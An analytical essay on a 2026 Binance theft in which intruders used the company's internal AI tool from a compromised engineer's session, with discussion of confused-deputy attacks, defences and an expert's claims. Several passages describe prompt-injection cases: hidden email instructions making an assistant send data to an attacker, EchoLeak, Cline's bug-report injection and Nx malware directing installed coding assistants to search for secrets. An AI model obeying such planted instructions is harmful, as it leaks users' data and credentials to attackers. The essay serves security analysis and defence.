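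In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. They also gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks, for programs in a simplified language. They related it to integrity of information flow, which roughly means that untrusted input does not influence what it shouldn't.

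That condition is hard to meet inside a language model. Hardy's compiler had separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. In a language model, anything in the input may influence any action the model proposes, so the software around the model has to decide whose authority each action uses. OWASP similarly recommends that the systems receiving the requests enforce permissions, rather than letting the model decide what is allowed.

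Sotiropoulos gives a modern version, also hypothetical. A coding assistant has a powerful token for managing settings on GitHub, a site where companies store code. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent that should have few privileges. An attacker sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public.

One way to test whether the tool in the Binance case was a confused deputy is to ask whether the real Engineer B would have been entitled to what it did if he had made the same requests. If so, his was the only authority that mattered, and the tool was not a confused deputy. It acted for an intruder, but within Engineer B's apparent rights. If he was not entitled to those actions and the tool would have carried them out for him anyway, it was a confused deputy, and had been one since before the intrusion.

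The published facts do not show which of these is true. A tool with an unchecked service account would closely fit Hardy's description of a confused deputy. A tool that acted as Engineer B would not fit it, and a tool that altered shared material would fit only if Engineer B could not have altered it himself. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesize that the Binance tool was a confused deputy, but this has not been established.

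The attackers' false identity does not help decide the matter, because Tymshare's compiler could have identified its customer correctly and still overwritten the billing records.

### Prompt injection and the wrong person in a valid session

Much of the public discussion of AI security is about prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an email containing a hidden request. When the recipient later asks an AI assistant to summarise the email thread, the assistant instead sends the conversation and its attachments to the attacker. The recipient is a legitimate user using the assistant properly, and the harmful instruction comes from the attacker's email.

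An intruder who uses an employee's open session can give the AI tool instructions through the same channel the employee would use. The intruder does not have to hide any text, and the model does not have to make a mistake. The published accounts of 20 October fit this better than prompt injection, since they mention no planted instructions.

Defences built into the model mostly target prompt injection. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, so that the company's rules come first, then the user's requests, and text in a document does not count as an order. The six agencies recommend a clear hierarchy like this, along with filters that look for malicious instructions in the input. An intruder in a valid session already has the user's place in the hierarchy. The filter has little to detect, because "run this script on that machine" is a normal request from an engineer. Even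 a model fully immune to prompt injection would carry it out.

A model can still help a little. It may refuse a request plainly meant for theft, or detect that an engineer is suddenly asking about systems he has never worked on. But intruders can phrase their requests as routine work, and engineers do change projects. The agencies point out a similar weakness in monitoring software, which learns normal behaviour and so tends to miss an impostor until something clearly abnormal happens.

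More useful defences outside the model include permission checks in the receiving system, credentials that expire when a job is done, and a fresh proof of identity before a risky action. *OWASP ASI03*, a guide from Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, is pessimistic about the last of these. It argues that agents act through tokens, so there is no one to ask for identification again and anyone who has the token counts as the agent's rightful user. This is a fair point about an agent that works alone overnight, but it is too strong for a tool that an employee uses at a desk, because the tool can ask that employee to touch a security key. An intruder working from another country would find that hard, although one who waited for the employee to approve something else might still get through.

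Misuse of a valid session can also lead to prompt injection, because the intruder may be able to plant instructions in documents that colleagues' AI assistants read. Model-level defences would then matter for the colleagues' sessions, but not for the one where the intruder started.

### What current guidance asks for

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's list of the ten main risks of AI agents, published in December 2025. The third risk is "identity and privilege abuse", and two other entries, on the agentic supply chain and on poisoned memory, cover much of the danger from shared material. Sotiropoulos explains identity and privilege abuse as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. That fits an unchecked service account well, but it largely leaves out an intruder who uses a properly limited tool from a stolen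 session, because the agent then has exactly the authority the company intended.

OWASP's separate list for language models has moved in the same direction. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition, but excessive agency has risen from sixth to third. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on research into thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. The magazine attributes the rise of excessive agency to practitioners' views, so the rise is better evidence of what worries them than of how often such failures occur.

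The six agencies are stricter than OWASP. They say companies should never give an AI agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks. A tool that could run commands on wallet engineers' computers at a crypto exchange would be very hard to reconcile with that advice. It is not known whether Binance's tool could do this.

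OWASP wants a tool to act in the context of its user, and the agencies want every agent to have a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys. A company can do both if each request carries the user's identity, to limit what the tool may do, and the tool's identity, to show that the tool did it. The company also needs both identities to compute U ∩ S, and having them would help investigators. If a tool borrows the engineer's account, the logs cannot easily distinguish its actions from the engineer's, and if it uses only a service account, they may not show which employee's session the request came from.

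It is harder to establish how many companies follow such advice. Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* cites the company's own 2026 forecast, in which 63 percent of organisations could not enforce limits on what their AI agents were used for, 60 percent could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent, and 55 percent could not isolate AI systems from the wider network. Kiteworks sells data-security products, so it benefits if these numbers look bad. The figures also measure organisations' controls rather than their agents' permissions. An organisation might be unable to enforce limits and still run only a harmless assistant that searches the staff handbook. The figures make it plausible that a large company would have an AI tool with loose controls, but they do not show how often a tool's S is larger than its users' U, which one would need to know to judge how likely that was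 at Binance.

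## Ori Segal's argument that the victim's AI was the new element

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, has argued most directly that the AI tool made this theft different from earlier ones. He spoke to a reporter on 12 November 2026, nine days after Binance disclosed the tool, and The Jerusalem Post published the interview the next day as *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

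Segal's company, Cybore, makes a system that looks for suspicious activity during Zoom calls. The attackers held at least one video call with Engineer B, so Segal has a commercial reason to emphasize fake interviews. But his claim about the AI tool concerns a step that Cybore's system would not have detected, so his business is only a weak reason to distrust it, although any security company benefits from a memorable quotation about a famous theft.

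### Segal's words and the newspaper's

"The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," Segal said. "It is that the victim did." He described the events of 20 October narrowly, saying the attackers had used an internal AI tool "as part of reaching two more engineers' computers".

The newspaper's wording is stronger than Segal's. According to its headline, the hackers "turned Binance's own internal AI into a weapon". The article's opening paraphrases Segal as saying that what was new was the use of Binance's AI models "to carry out the attack". But in the words quoted, Segal describes the tool as playing a part in one step, nine days before any money moved. The word "weapon" suggests that the tool itself did the damage, which Segal did not say.

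The phrase "workplace AI security failures" comes from the newspaper's summary under the headline. Segal is not quoted as saying that the AI tool failed. His quoted remarks would fit just as well if an intruder had used a tool that was working normally.

Only the reporter's paraphrase is available for Segal's list of the steps he considers conventional and for his view of what security specialists have been paying attention to.

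1. The attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools in reaching two more engineers' computers.
2. Every other step was conventional. "None of it required a model," Segal said.
3. Most security specialists have asked what attackers can do with AI, and few have asked what attackers can do with the AI tools that companies use.
4. The Binance theft is "the first large incident where that question appears in the public record".
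5. Therefore, the new element in the theft is that the victim had AI.

Segal's conclusion is slightly imprecise. Many companies that suffered break-ins before October 2026 had AI tools, so Segal presumably means that intruders' use of the victim's AI was new. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the claim about attention, since the theft could be the first of its kind even if specialists had been predicting it for years. That claim gives readers a reason to care, because it suggests that companies have neglected the danger.

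### Segal's evidence about the AI step

Segal seems to have relied on public accounts. He told the newspaper that there was no public information about how convincing the fake employer's online presence had been, and that he had no information about whether anyone at Binance had delayed reporting a problem. Binance or the press had already published everything in his description of 20 October.

So Segal's statement does not confirm Binance's. If Binance's promised technical account describes the AI tool's role differently, his argument will have to change too. But he read the existing record carefully, and his phrase "as part of reaching" two computers does not exaggerate the tool's role the way some press accounts did.

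Binance had mixed incentives in disclosing that the attackers used its AI tool. An exchange gains nothing from admitting that its own software helped a thief, which makes the admission more believable. But a company that has lost $6.34 billion may prefer to describe the attack as elaborate, and an AI tool makes it sound more so. These incentives give more reason to question how much Binance emphasized the tool than whether the attackers used it.

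### Whether the other steps were conventional

Segal lists five conventional steps: a poisoned package manager (the tampered Homebrew), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials, and an overly broad deployment permission. The first four match the published chronology, but the fifth is partly a judgement. Binance reported a stolen deployment token, but some wallet engineers may need to start containers close to the signing service, and outsiders don't know how far this token's permissions went beyond that need.

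Fake job interviews are not new. In March 2022, thieves took about $620 million from Ronin, a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity. The news site The Block later reported that they had got in by offering a senior engineer a fake job and sending him a document containing spyware. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after that theft.

Stealing cryptocurrency without stealing the keys also has a precedent. In February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor. The attackers had taken over the computer of a developer at Safe, whose wallet software Bybit used, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, which gave the attackers control of the wallet.

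The personal photos and videos that Binance mentioned in describing the deception of Engineer B are refinements of an old method. Binance called the deception unusually advanced, but a company has a reason to say that when its own engineer was deceived.

The withdrawals of 29 October are a bigger problem for Segal's argument, because nothing on his list corresponds to the transaction-authorisation method the attackers used. That method may be a variation on what happened at Bybit, or it may be new. If it is new, the AI tool was at most one of two new elements, and the other had a much more direct role in taking the money. The evidence supports his premise well for the break-in but does not prove it for the theft itself.

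### What "None of it required a model" covers

In the article, this quotation follows the reporter's statement that, "aside from that" (the use of Binance's AI), every step was carried out classically. Read in this order, "none of it" refers only to the conventional steps, and Segal makes no claim about whether the 20 October step needed a model.

However, reporters sometimes rearrange interviews, and on its own the sentence could refer to the whole attack. Segal would then be saying that the attackers used the AI tool but could have succeeded without a model. This is consistent with his conclusion, since a method can be new without being necessary. But it would make the conclusion much less important, because a company that removed its AI tool would still be open to the same attack by another route.

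Neither reading shows that the attackers had no AI of their own. Segal's evidence concerns only whether the attack required a model, and a model can make a step faster or cheaper even when the step doesn't require one. His contrast between the attacker's AI and the victim's is best read as a statement about what Binance has disclosed.

A further difficulty is that an attack can require an AI tool without requiring its language model. Suppose Binance's tool acted through a service account with permission to run commands on colleagues' computers. An intruder could have exploited that account just as well through an ordinary web form with a menu of commands. The step would have required the tool's permissions, but the model would have been little more than a way to enter the request.

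In that case, the method is an old one. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, has for years included the abuse of software deployment tools, which administrators use to install software and run commands across a company. Intruders who get into such a tool can use it to move to other computers on the network. If the attackers used Binance's AI tool this way, "the victim had AI" describes the product they misused, but the way they misused it was not new.

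Segal could give two answers to this objection. The model may have done something that a web form could not, such as working out from scattered documents which computers mattered and how to reach them. Or Binance may have given the tool unusually wide permissions because it was an AI tool. An assistant that can help with any task needs access to far more systems than a program that installs updates. In that case, the dangerous permissions would have existed because of the model, even if it contributed little to the theft itself.

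Either answer would make the AI part of the explanation and give real grounds for calling its role new. Choosing between them, or rejecting both, would require knowing the tool's permissions and what the attackers asked it to do, and Binance has published neither.

### How much attention victims' AI tools had received

The first reactions to the theft support Segal's view of where people look. On 30 October, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported commentator Eric Schiffer's warning that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking. Three days later, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reported that security experts believed North Korean hackers were using AI to research targets and deceive people. Neither article could have discussed Binance's AI tool, because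 Binance had not yet mentioned it, but they show that attackers' AI was the natural subject when the facts were missing.

Binance's plans also lean towards using AI as a defence. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, the company is investing more in AI-enabled detection and working on a security research fund and projects with leading AI companies. The projects might include work on the risks of internal tools, but Binance had not described them in that much detail.

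Even so, Segal overstates the neglect. Many people had already asked his question, and one had asked it about this theft. On 2 November, the day before Binance disclosed the AI tool, Lee Kwang-wook (이광욱, 2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* warned that an AI agent a company has adopted can become the path of an attack. Lee, a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, wrote that attackers can abuse the accounts and permissions a company has properly given its AI. He argued that the company must therefore check whether it has allowed the work being done, as well as who has logged in. He ended by asking executives whose instructions their company's AI will carry out, and how far.

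That is nearly Segal's question, posed ten days earlier. Lee's main example was prompt injection, which is probably not what happened at Binance, but his point about properly granted permissions applies equally to an intruder using an employee's computer. He was less convincing when he argued that the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools because they had broken into one of the world's best-defended exchanges. Thieves had broken into well-defended cryptocurrency companies before such tools existed, so the break-in is weak evidence that these attackers used them.

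The trade press had covered the subject too. In August, *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) discussed agents that operate with legitimate credentials and improvise. In September, *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (The Hacker News, 2026) described how agents can combine credentials and tools to reach systems beyond their direct permissions. *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), published on the same day as Lee's column, was an interview with Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, about giving agents separate identities and restricting their commands and network access. The guidance from six national cyber security agencies in May 2026 had gone further by including an invented case of a malicious employee misusing a company's agent.

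An older demonstration resembles the events of 20 October even more closely. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed how an intruder who had taken over an employee's account could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to attack colleagues at the same company. Copilot could find the employee's frequent contacts and draft messages to them in the employee's style, which the intruder could then use in the attack.

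Segal may still be right that victims' AI gets less attention than attackers' AI. Nobody seems to have counted the work on each, and several of these warnings came from companies with something to sell. But "few have asked" is true only relative to the much larger number who write about AI-assisted hacking.

### What other commentators made of the tool

Few specialists have commented publicly on the novelty of Binance's AI tool. Barnhart, the researcher Reuters quoted after the 3 November report, spoke about fake interviews and the number of attempts against Binance. His remarks support Segal's view that the interview was conventional but do not address the AI tool. Schiffer and Lee gave their views before Binance disclosed the tool.

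Landymore, a journalist, came closest to agreeing with Segal. A week before the interview, he presented the theft as a cautionary tale for a time when employers were adopting AI everywhere. Like Segal, he emphasized the victim's AI, but his main example was the June download. Segal places that download among the conventional steps, and his version fits the facts better.

The post on the blog Makhana Mornings comes closest to a dissent. It treated the theft mainly as a matter of developers' access, emphasizing how much the attackers could do once they controlled certain engineers' computers, with the AI tool as one example among several. The argument does not depend on its author's standing, though a small blog carries little authority. It is compatible with the tool being new, and differs from Segal's only on whether the new element deserves the most attention.

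### Earlier cases

Whether the Binance theft was the first, as Segal claims, depends on what counts as using a victim's AI. An attacker might give the AI instructions directly, plant instructions in something it reads, or steal the credentials stored with it. Examples of each were public before October 2026.

Nx is a free tool that programmers use to build software. On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions that stayed available for about five hours. The malicious code searched each infected computer for passwords, tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked whether the programmer had installed an AI coding assistant from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, and if so told the assistant to look for sensitive files. It then posted what it found to public pages under the victims' own GitHub accounts. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets in the stolen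 material, and the attackers used some of them to make thousands of private code repositories public.

In this case, the attackers used the victims' AI. They brought no model and relied on assistants that were already installed, with whatever access the programmers had given them. The case differs from Binance in two ways. The assistants were commercial products on individual programmers' computers, while Binance's tool was internal to the company. The assistants also searched the computers they were on but did not help the attackers reach others.

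**Salesloft Drift, August 2025.** Drift, sold by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on business websites. Customers connected it to their Salesforce databases, where they kept sales and support records. Attackers stole the tokens that made these connections work and used them to copy data from the databases between 8 and 18 August. Google, which investigated, said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

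The attackers stole the permissions of Drift's AI chat agent and used its tokens to access the databases directly, without going through its language model. Any other software with the same connections would have been equally useful to them.

EchoLeak (June 2025) was a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and when the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could pass confidential information to the attacker. Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot* calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to open a link or a file. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak was not an incident,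 but it shows that researchers had already asked Segal's question.

Cline makes an AI coding assistant and also used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. On 9 February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions hidden in the title of a bug report could make this agent run commands, and that an attacker could then reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Eight days later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's program, which installed an unrelated AI agent on users' computers. Programmers downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. Khan believes the culprit copied his method.

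If Khan is right, Cline is the closest precedent for Binance. In both cases, attackers used a company's own AI tool to help obtain a credential, then used the credential for the main attack. But Cline's attackers reached its agent from outside, by prompt injection, while Binance's attackers probably gave the tool instructions from inside, through an employee's computer.

In two other incidents from 2026, the AI was the intruder's rather than the victim's. Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies* describes a ransomware gang that used a commercial coding assistant to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. Schuett writes about an accidental intrusion by OpenAI into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

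| Case | What attackers did with the victim's AI | Scale | Precedent for Binance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Nothing known; researchers showed it could leak data | No known victims | No, a research finding |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stole its tokens | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | Only if stealing a tool's credentials counts |
| Nx, August 2025 | Told it to search for sensitive files | 2,349 secrets | Yes |
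| Cline, February 2026 | Probably made it run commands that led to a credential | About 4,000 downloads | Yes, if Khan's account is right |

### Whether "large" saves the claim

Segal claimed only that the Binance theft was the first large attack of this kind in the public record. If size is measured in money, he has a strong case, since nobody has attributed a loss anywhere near $6.34 billion to the Nx or Cline attacks.

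The claim is weaker if incidents are judged by their number of victims. The Nx attack exposed secrets belonging to a great many programmers and organisations, and security companies drew attention to the role of the AI assistants within days. If that counts as a large incident, the question Segal raised was already public fourteen months before the Binance theft.

The Drift case creates a different problem, because its relevance depends on what happened inside Binance. If the attackers broke into Binance's AI tool and took its stored credentials, they did roughly what the Drift attackers had done in a case that affected more than 700 organisations. Segal could not then exclude Drift because of its model's lack of involvement, since Binance's model might not have been involved either. If the attackers instead gave instructions to Binance's tool, Nx is a good comparison and Drift is a poor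 one.

The size of the Binance theft also comes mostly from steps that did not involve the AI tool. If the same hot wallets had held a hundredth as much, the loss would have been about $63 million, and the thieves would have used the AI tool in the same way. "Large" therefore describes the theft as a whole and is a poor measure of how far anyone had gone in exploiting a victim's AI.

A narrower version of the claim is better supported. Among these cases, Binance is the first in which a company has reported that intruders used its internal AI tool to move from one employee's computer to others, and the first to end in a theft of billions of dollars. An earlier victim may have had a similar intrusion without disclosing it, since companies rarely publish step-by-step accounts.

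## Which failures the theft depended on, and the safeguards against them

Lawyers use the but-for test to decide whether one event caused another. Under this test, a security failure was a necessary cause of the theft if the theft would not have happened without it. Attackers in a long intrusion must get through each stage to reach the next, so there are usually several necessary causes, and the test does not rank them.

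The answer also depends on what counts as "the theft". It is more useful to ask whether these attackers would still have taken about $6.34 billion on 29 October without a given failure. Hardly any single failure was necessary for someone to rob Binance eventually, because attackers who had spent five months on the exchange would probably have tried again after a setback.

The test has a well-known weakness when attackers have more than one way in. If they took one route while another was open, closing the first might not have stopped the theft. This makes the AI tool the hardest part of the chain to judge.

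### The June infection

Binance removed the tampered copy of Homebrew by replacing Engineer A's computer, but the attackers kept what they had learned about the wallet team. According to *바이낸스 63억 달러 해킹, 시작은 AI 코딩 도구 설치…사내 AI 도구까지 악용당했다* (채, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, the attackers used this information to choose their next targets.

The June infection probably saved the attackers time, but the theft probably didn't depend on it. Engineer B's profile on a recruitment platform showed that he worked at Binance, and his job title does not place him on the wallet team, so the attackers could have found him without the June information. That information would have been more useful on 20 October, when they needed to know whose computers to take over. But by then they were inside the company, and might have found the same names in a staff directory or the change history of some shared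 code.

A company can guard against such downloads by giving engineers a catalogue of checked software and blocking installations from anywhere else. This causes delays because someone has to check each new program, and engineers who want a popular new coding tool will be tempted to bypass the block.

Leaked information needs a different response, because a company cannot reset it like a password. The company can treat the people concerned as likely targets, watch their computers more closely and keep powerful credentials off those machines. These precautions are hard to sustain in a small team, because the restricted engineers also keep the wallets running and the restrictions have no obvious end date. Engineer A's case shows why they are needed. Four months after the attackers learned what his job was, his computer held a deployment token that was enough to start the theft.

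### The coding test on a work computer

The theft depended much more clearly on the September infection. The attackers worked from Engineer B's computer on 20 October, and the published accounts mention no other foothold at that time. If he had run the "assignment" somewhere else, the attackers would have had to start again with another employee, and could hardly have been ready nine days later.

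Binance's security chief, Jimmy Su, warned about the fake-interview method in July 2026, after the June infection but before Engineer B's interviews. It is not known whether Engineer B had seen the warning. Even if he had, a general warning may not help someone who believes his own interview is real.

Segal doubts that anyone can learn to spot a fake interview reliably. He told The Jerusalem Post that a genuine coding interview also involves building something, running it and adding other people's code, and that "anyone offering a reliable tell is guessing". He advises candidates to resist pressure for quick results and ask whether the task has to be done on a particular device. His main advice is to run unvetted code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He would also keep such code off personal computers that hold valuable projects.

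"A disposable virtual machine costs nothing and removes the entire attack," Segal said. Its main advantage is that it protects people who haven't noticed anything wrong. The protection on Engineer B's computer missed the malware in his assignment, so another safeguard that relied on recognising the malware would probably have failed too.

Both of Segal's claims are too strong, though. The software may be free, but setting up a virtual machine takes time, and a candidate in a live interview is under pressure to start. Malicious code can still do a lot of harm if the user shares folders with the virtual machine, signs in to work accounts inside it or leaves it connected to the company's internal network. A fake interviewer can also ask the candidate to install something else on the real computer, such as a video-call program.

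The advice would not have prevented the June infection either. Engineer A wanted Homebrew so he could install tools on the computer he worked on, so a copy in a machine he was about to delete would have been useless to him.

Segal's rule also relies on the employee to follow it. Engineer B downloaded the assignment onto his work computer because the interviewer told him to, and someone secretly looking for another job is unlikely to ask his employer for a safe place to do the test. A company can instead enforce the rule by having engineers do all their coding on isolated remote machines and blocking unfamiliar programs on their laptops. That would be more reliable than advice, but it costs money and slows down people whose work is largely running new code.

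### Whether employees will report an infection

Segal pointed out that an employee who suspects a job interview has infected his computer has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means telling his employer that he used a company laptop to interview elsewhere. Segal recommended that companies announce in advance that they will not punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

He said he had "no information either way" on whether fear had delayed a report at Binance. The published accounts do not say whether Engineer B suspected anything, and the malware tried to hide its traces, so he may have had nothing to report.

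If he did have suspicions, even a late report would have helped. He downloaded the assignment in September, at least 20 days before the attackers used his computer to reach the wallet engineers and at least 29 days before the theft. Binance could have replaced his computer and searched for other signs of the attackers at any point in that time.

A company can easily promise not to punish an employee, but it is harder to make him believe it. Even if the company doesn't dismiss him, his manager will still know that he wanted to leave, and may remember it when deciding on promotions. Companies could reduce this risk by letting staff report to a security team that doesn't tell managers why an employee was running the code, though people on a small team might still guess.

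A blanket promise could also protect a reckless employee, or a dishonest one who let the attackers in and then claimed to be a victim. The company could limit the promise to people who report promptly and honestly. But every condition gives a frightened employee something to worry about, and one who has already waited a week may decide he no longer qualifies. Since a late report is much better than none, the company should probably accept some undeserved leniency.

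### Nine days with access to the wallet engineers' computers

The attackers controlled the computers of Engineers A and C from 20 October, and the theft began on 29 October. If Binance had discovered the intrusion during those nine days, it could have disconnected the computers and cancelled the credentials on them. The theft would then very probably have failed, so the lack of detection passes the but-for test.

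It's less clear that the attackers needed all nine days. They may have spent the time learning how the wallet-signing service worked, or been ready within hours and waited for a convenient moment. A company that expects to detect intruders within a week cannot assume that the next group will take that long to steal funds.

The usual safeguard is monitoring software that raises an alert when, for instance, one employee's computer starts to control another's. Such software also raises false alarms. To use invented numbers, if a company monitored 10,000 computers and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand each day, the security team would get ten false alarms a day, or 90 over nine days, and would have to find the alerts about three compromised computers among them. If the software wrongly flagged one in a hundred each day, there would be 900 false alarms over the same period. Making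 the software less sensitive reduces false alarms but makes it more likely to miss a careful intruder.

A company can also plant decoy credentials on engineers' computers. The decoys give access to nothing, and employees have no reason to use them, so any attempt to use one strongly suggests an intruder. Decoys are cheap and cause few false alarms, but they won't catch an intruder who already knows which credential he wants and uses only that one.

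### The deployment token

The attackers used the token from Engineer A's computer to start a container on Binance's wallet infrastructure. Without it, or another credential that allowed the same thing, they could not have attacked the signing service in the way they did. The theft therefore depended on the token, unless a similar credential was easy to get from Engineer C's computer. The attackers used A's credentials even though they were working from C's computer, which suggests that C's credentials were less useful to them.

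Segal described the deployment permission as "over-broad". If he is right, a narrower token might have let Engineer A update a few named programs but not run new code near the signing service. It is difficult to narrow a DevOps engineer's token, because the job requires deploying and repairing many programs, and a token that is too narrow can prolong an outage.

Making tokens expire quickly would help against a thief who copies one and uses it days later, but less against one who still controls the computer and can copy the replacement. In the Bybit theft of February 2025, the attackers controlled the computer of a developer at Safe. Safe reported in March 2025 that the developer's cloud sessions required a new login every twelve hours, and that the attackers used those sessions while they were active.

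A company can also tie a token to one computer, so that a copy does not work on any other. This would have stopped the attackers from using A's token on C's computer, but they also controlled A's computer and could have tried to use the token there.

Requiring a second engineer to approve each deployment might not have stopped the theft if approval took only a click, because the attackers controlled the computers of two wallet engineers and could have approved the deployment themselves. The approval would have to require something they could not operate remotely, such as a physical security key that the second engineer must touch. Even then, that engineer has to look at what he is approving, and people who approve dozens of routine changes a week tend to stop looking.

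The company could also allow only containers that its own build system has produced and checked to run. A thief with a deployment token could then start Binance's programs but not his own. But emergency repairs would be slower, and the build system would become another target.

### A signing service that accepted the requests

채 reports that reaching the wallet-signing service let the attackers move money without going through the normal withdrawal procedure. TRM Labs, looking from outside, similarly judged that someone had breached the infrastructure that signs for the hot wallets, because valid signatures had appeared on several different blockchains.

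The theft probably depended on this failure. If the service had refused every request that did not match a withdrawal recorded elsewhere, the attackers could not have stolen the funds just by starting a container beside it. They would also have had to forge the withdrawal records, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they had access to those.

Binance's wallets did have one relevant protection, multi-party computation (MPC), in which several machines each hold part of the signing power and must cooperate to produce a signature. A thief who copies the secret from one machine cannot sign anything with it. But the machines will cooperate on any request they accept as valid, so MPC does not help if the attackers can submit such a request.

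The direct safeguard is for the signing service to check each request against an approval from a separate system that an engineer with a deployment token cannot alter. The drawback is that this second system must run at all hours, because customers cannot withdraw if it fails.

A limit on the amount the service can sign for would reduce the loss even if a false request got through. Suppose the limit were $200 million an hour across all hot wallets. The transfers of 29 October lasted three hours and fifty-one minutes, or 3.85 hours, so the most the attackers could have taken in that time would have been

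3.85 × $200 million = $770 million,

about 12 percent of the actual loss. A limit would also delay honest customers on a day when many of them wanted their money at once, and an exchange that pays slowly on such a day can make a panic worse. People could approve payments above the limit, but they would need a trustworthy view of what they were approving, which Bybit's staff did not have.

Binance could also have kept less cryptocurrency in its hot wallets and more in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline. If the hot wallets had held $1 billion, the attackers could not have taken $6.34 billion from them. But staff would have had to refill the hot wallets more often, and each refill gives attackers an opportunity. The Bybit thieves, for example, struck during a routine transfer out of a cold wallet.

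### Transfers that continued after the halt

Suspending withdrawals did not stop the thieves, because some of their transfers no longer needed Binance's withdrawal system. 채 identifies the method as EIP-7702, a feature Ethereum introduced in May 2025. It lets a wallet delegate authority over its transactions to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. The attackers set up a malicious delegation and could keep moving assets after Binance closed normal withdrawals. This supports the earlier inference that they had given themselves a standing right to the funds.

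On 31 October, when the source of the attackers' authority was still unconfirmed, 채 reported that only one of the 50 signing transactions they used to create it had worked.

The theft would have happened without this failure, but the loss would have been smaller, though the difference may be modest. TRM Labs estimated that most of the money moved within about 20 minutes of the first transfer at 20:05 UTC, which leaves less than half for the remaining three and a half hours. The last unauthorised transfer was about 2,962 ether, Ethereum's currency. Even at $10,000 per ether, that would be less than 0.5% of the total. EIP-7702 also works only on Ethereum and compatible networks, so it can't explain the loss of bitcoin or XRP.

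The first transfers were so fast that most of the money would have been stolen even if a security team had received an alert at 20:05, understood it and stopped every transfer by 20:25, which would have been a very good response. An automatic limit on signing avoids this delay because it does not have to wait for anyone to understand the alert.

The signing service could also refuse to sign delegations. A limit on amounts might not block one, because a delegation can give away control of a wallet without itself moving any money. An exchange would lose some convenience, since delegation can combine several payments into one transaction, but a hot wallet can pay withdrawals without it.

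An emergency stop that turned off all signing would also make it impossible to cancel a delegation, because that takes a new signature from the wallet. Binance needed a separate procedure to regain control because of its MPC system, and had to build its procedures for revoking authority while money was still leaving. It would have been better to prepare and practise them beforehand, though that takes skilled people's time and the exercise must cover ways of losing control that nobody has yet tried.

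Stopping withdrawals also has drawbacks. In a recovery update on the afternoon of 31 October, Binance (2026) still described reopening withdrawals as its next milestone. Customers who had lost nothing in the theft could not withdraw their money for more than a day and a half. A company that halts withdrawals at every suspicious transfer would soon lose those customers, so it has a reason to hesitate in the minutes when hesitation loses the most money.

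### How much depended on the AI tool

One view is that the AI tool was a necessary cause of the theft, even if the later steps were ordinary, because it helped the attackers reach the engineers whose access mattered. Engineer B's computer apparently did not hold what the attackers needed. The deployment token was on Engineer A's computer, which they reached on 20 October with the tool's help.

The timing gives this view some support. The attackers had been on Engineer B's computer since September but, in the accounts, they first reached a wallet engineer from it on 20 October. They had at least 20 days to use another route, and might have done so if an easy one had existed.

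The opposing view is that the attackers had other routes, since they had a foothold inside the company and plenty of time. They could have looked for passwords in shared documents, sent a harmful file to a wallet engineer from Engineer B's account, or altered code that the wallet team used. They had also infected Engineer A's computer in June without using Binance's AI tool. On this view, the token and the signing service determined the size of the loss, and the AI tool at most affected how soon the theft happened.

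The weeks before 20 October are also consistent with this view. The attackers may have been quietly studying the company during that time, or they may have left Engineer B's computer alone to avoid notice. Their choice of the AI tool shows only that it looked like the best route to them, and is little evidence of how good the next-best route was.

채 reported on 31 October that Binance had found points of intrusion besides the first laptop. These may be the same ones that the 3 November report later described, including Engineer B's computer and the AI tool itself, so they aren't necessarily evidence of other routes.

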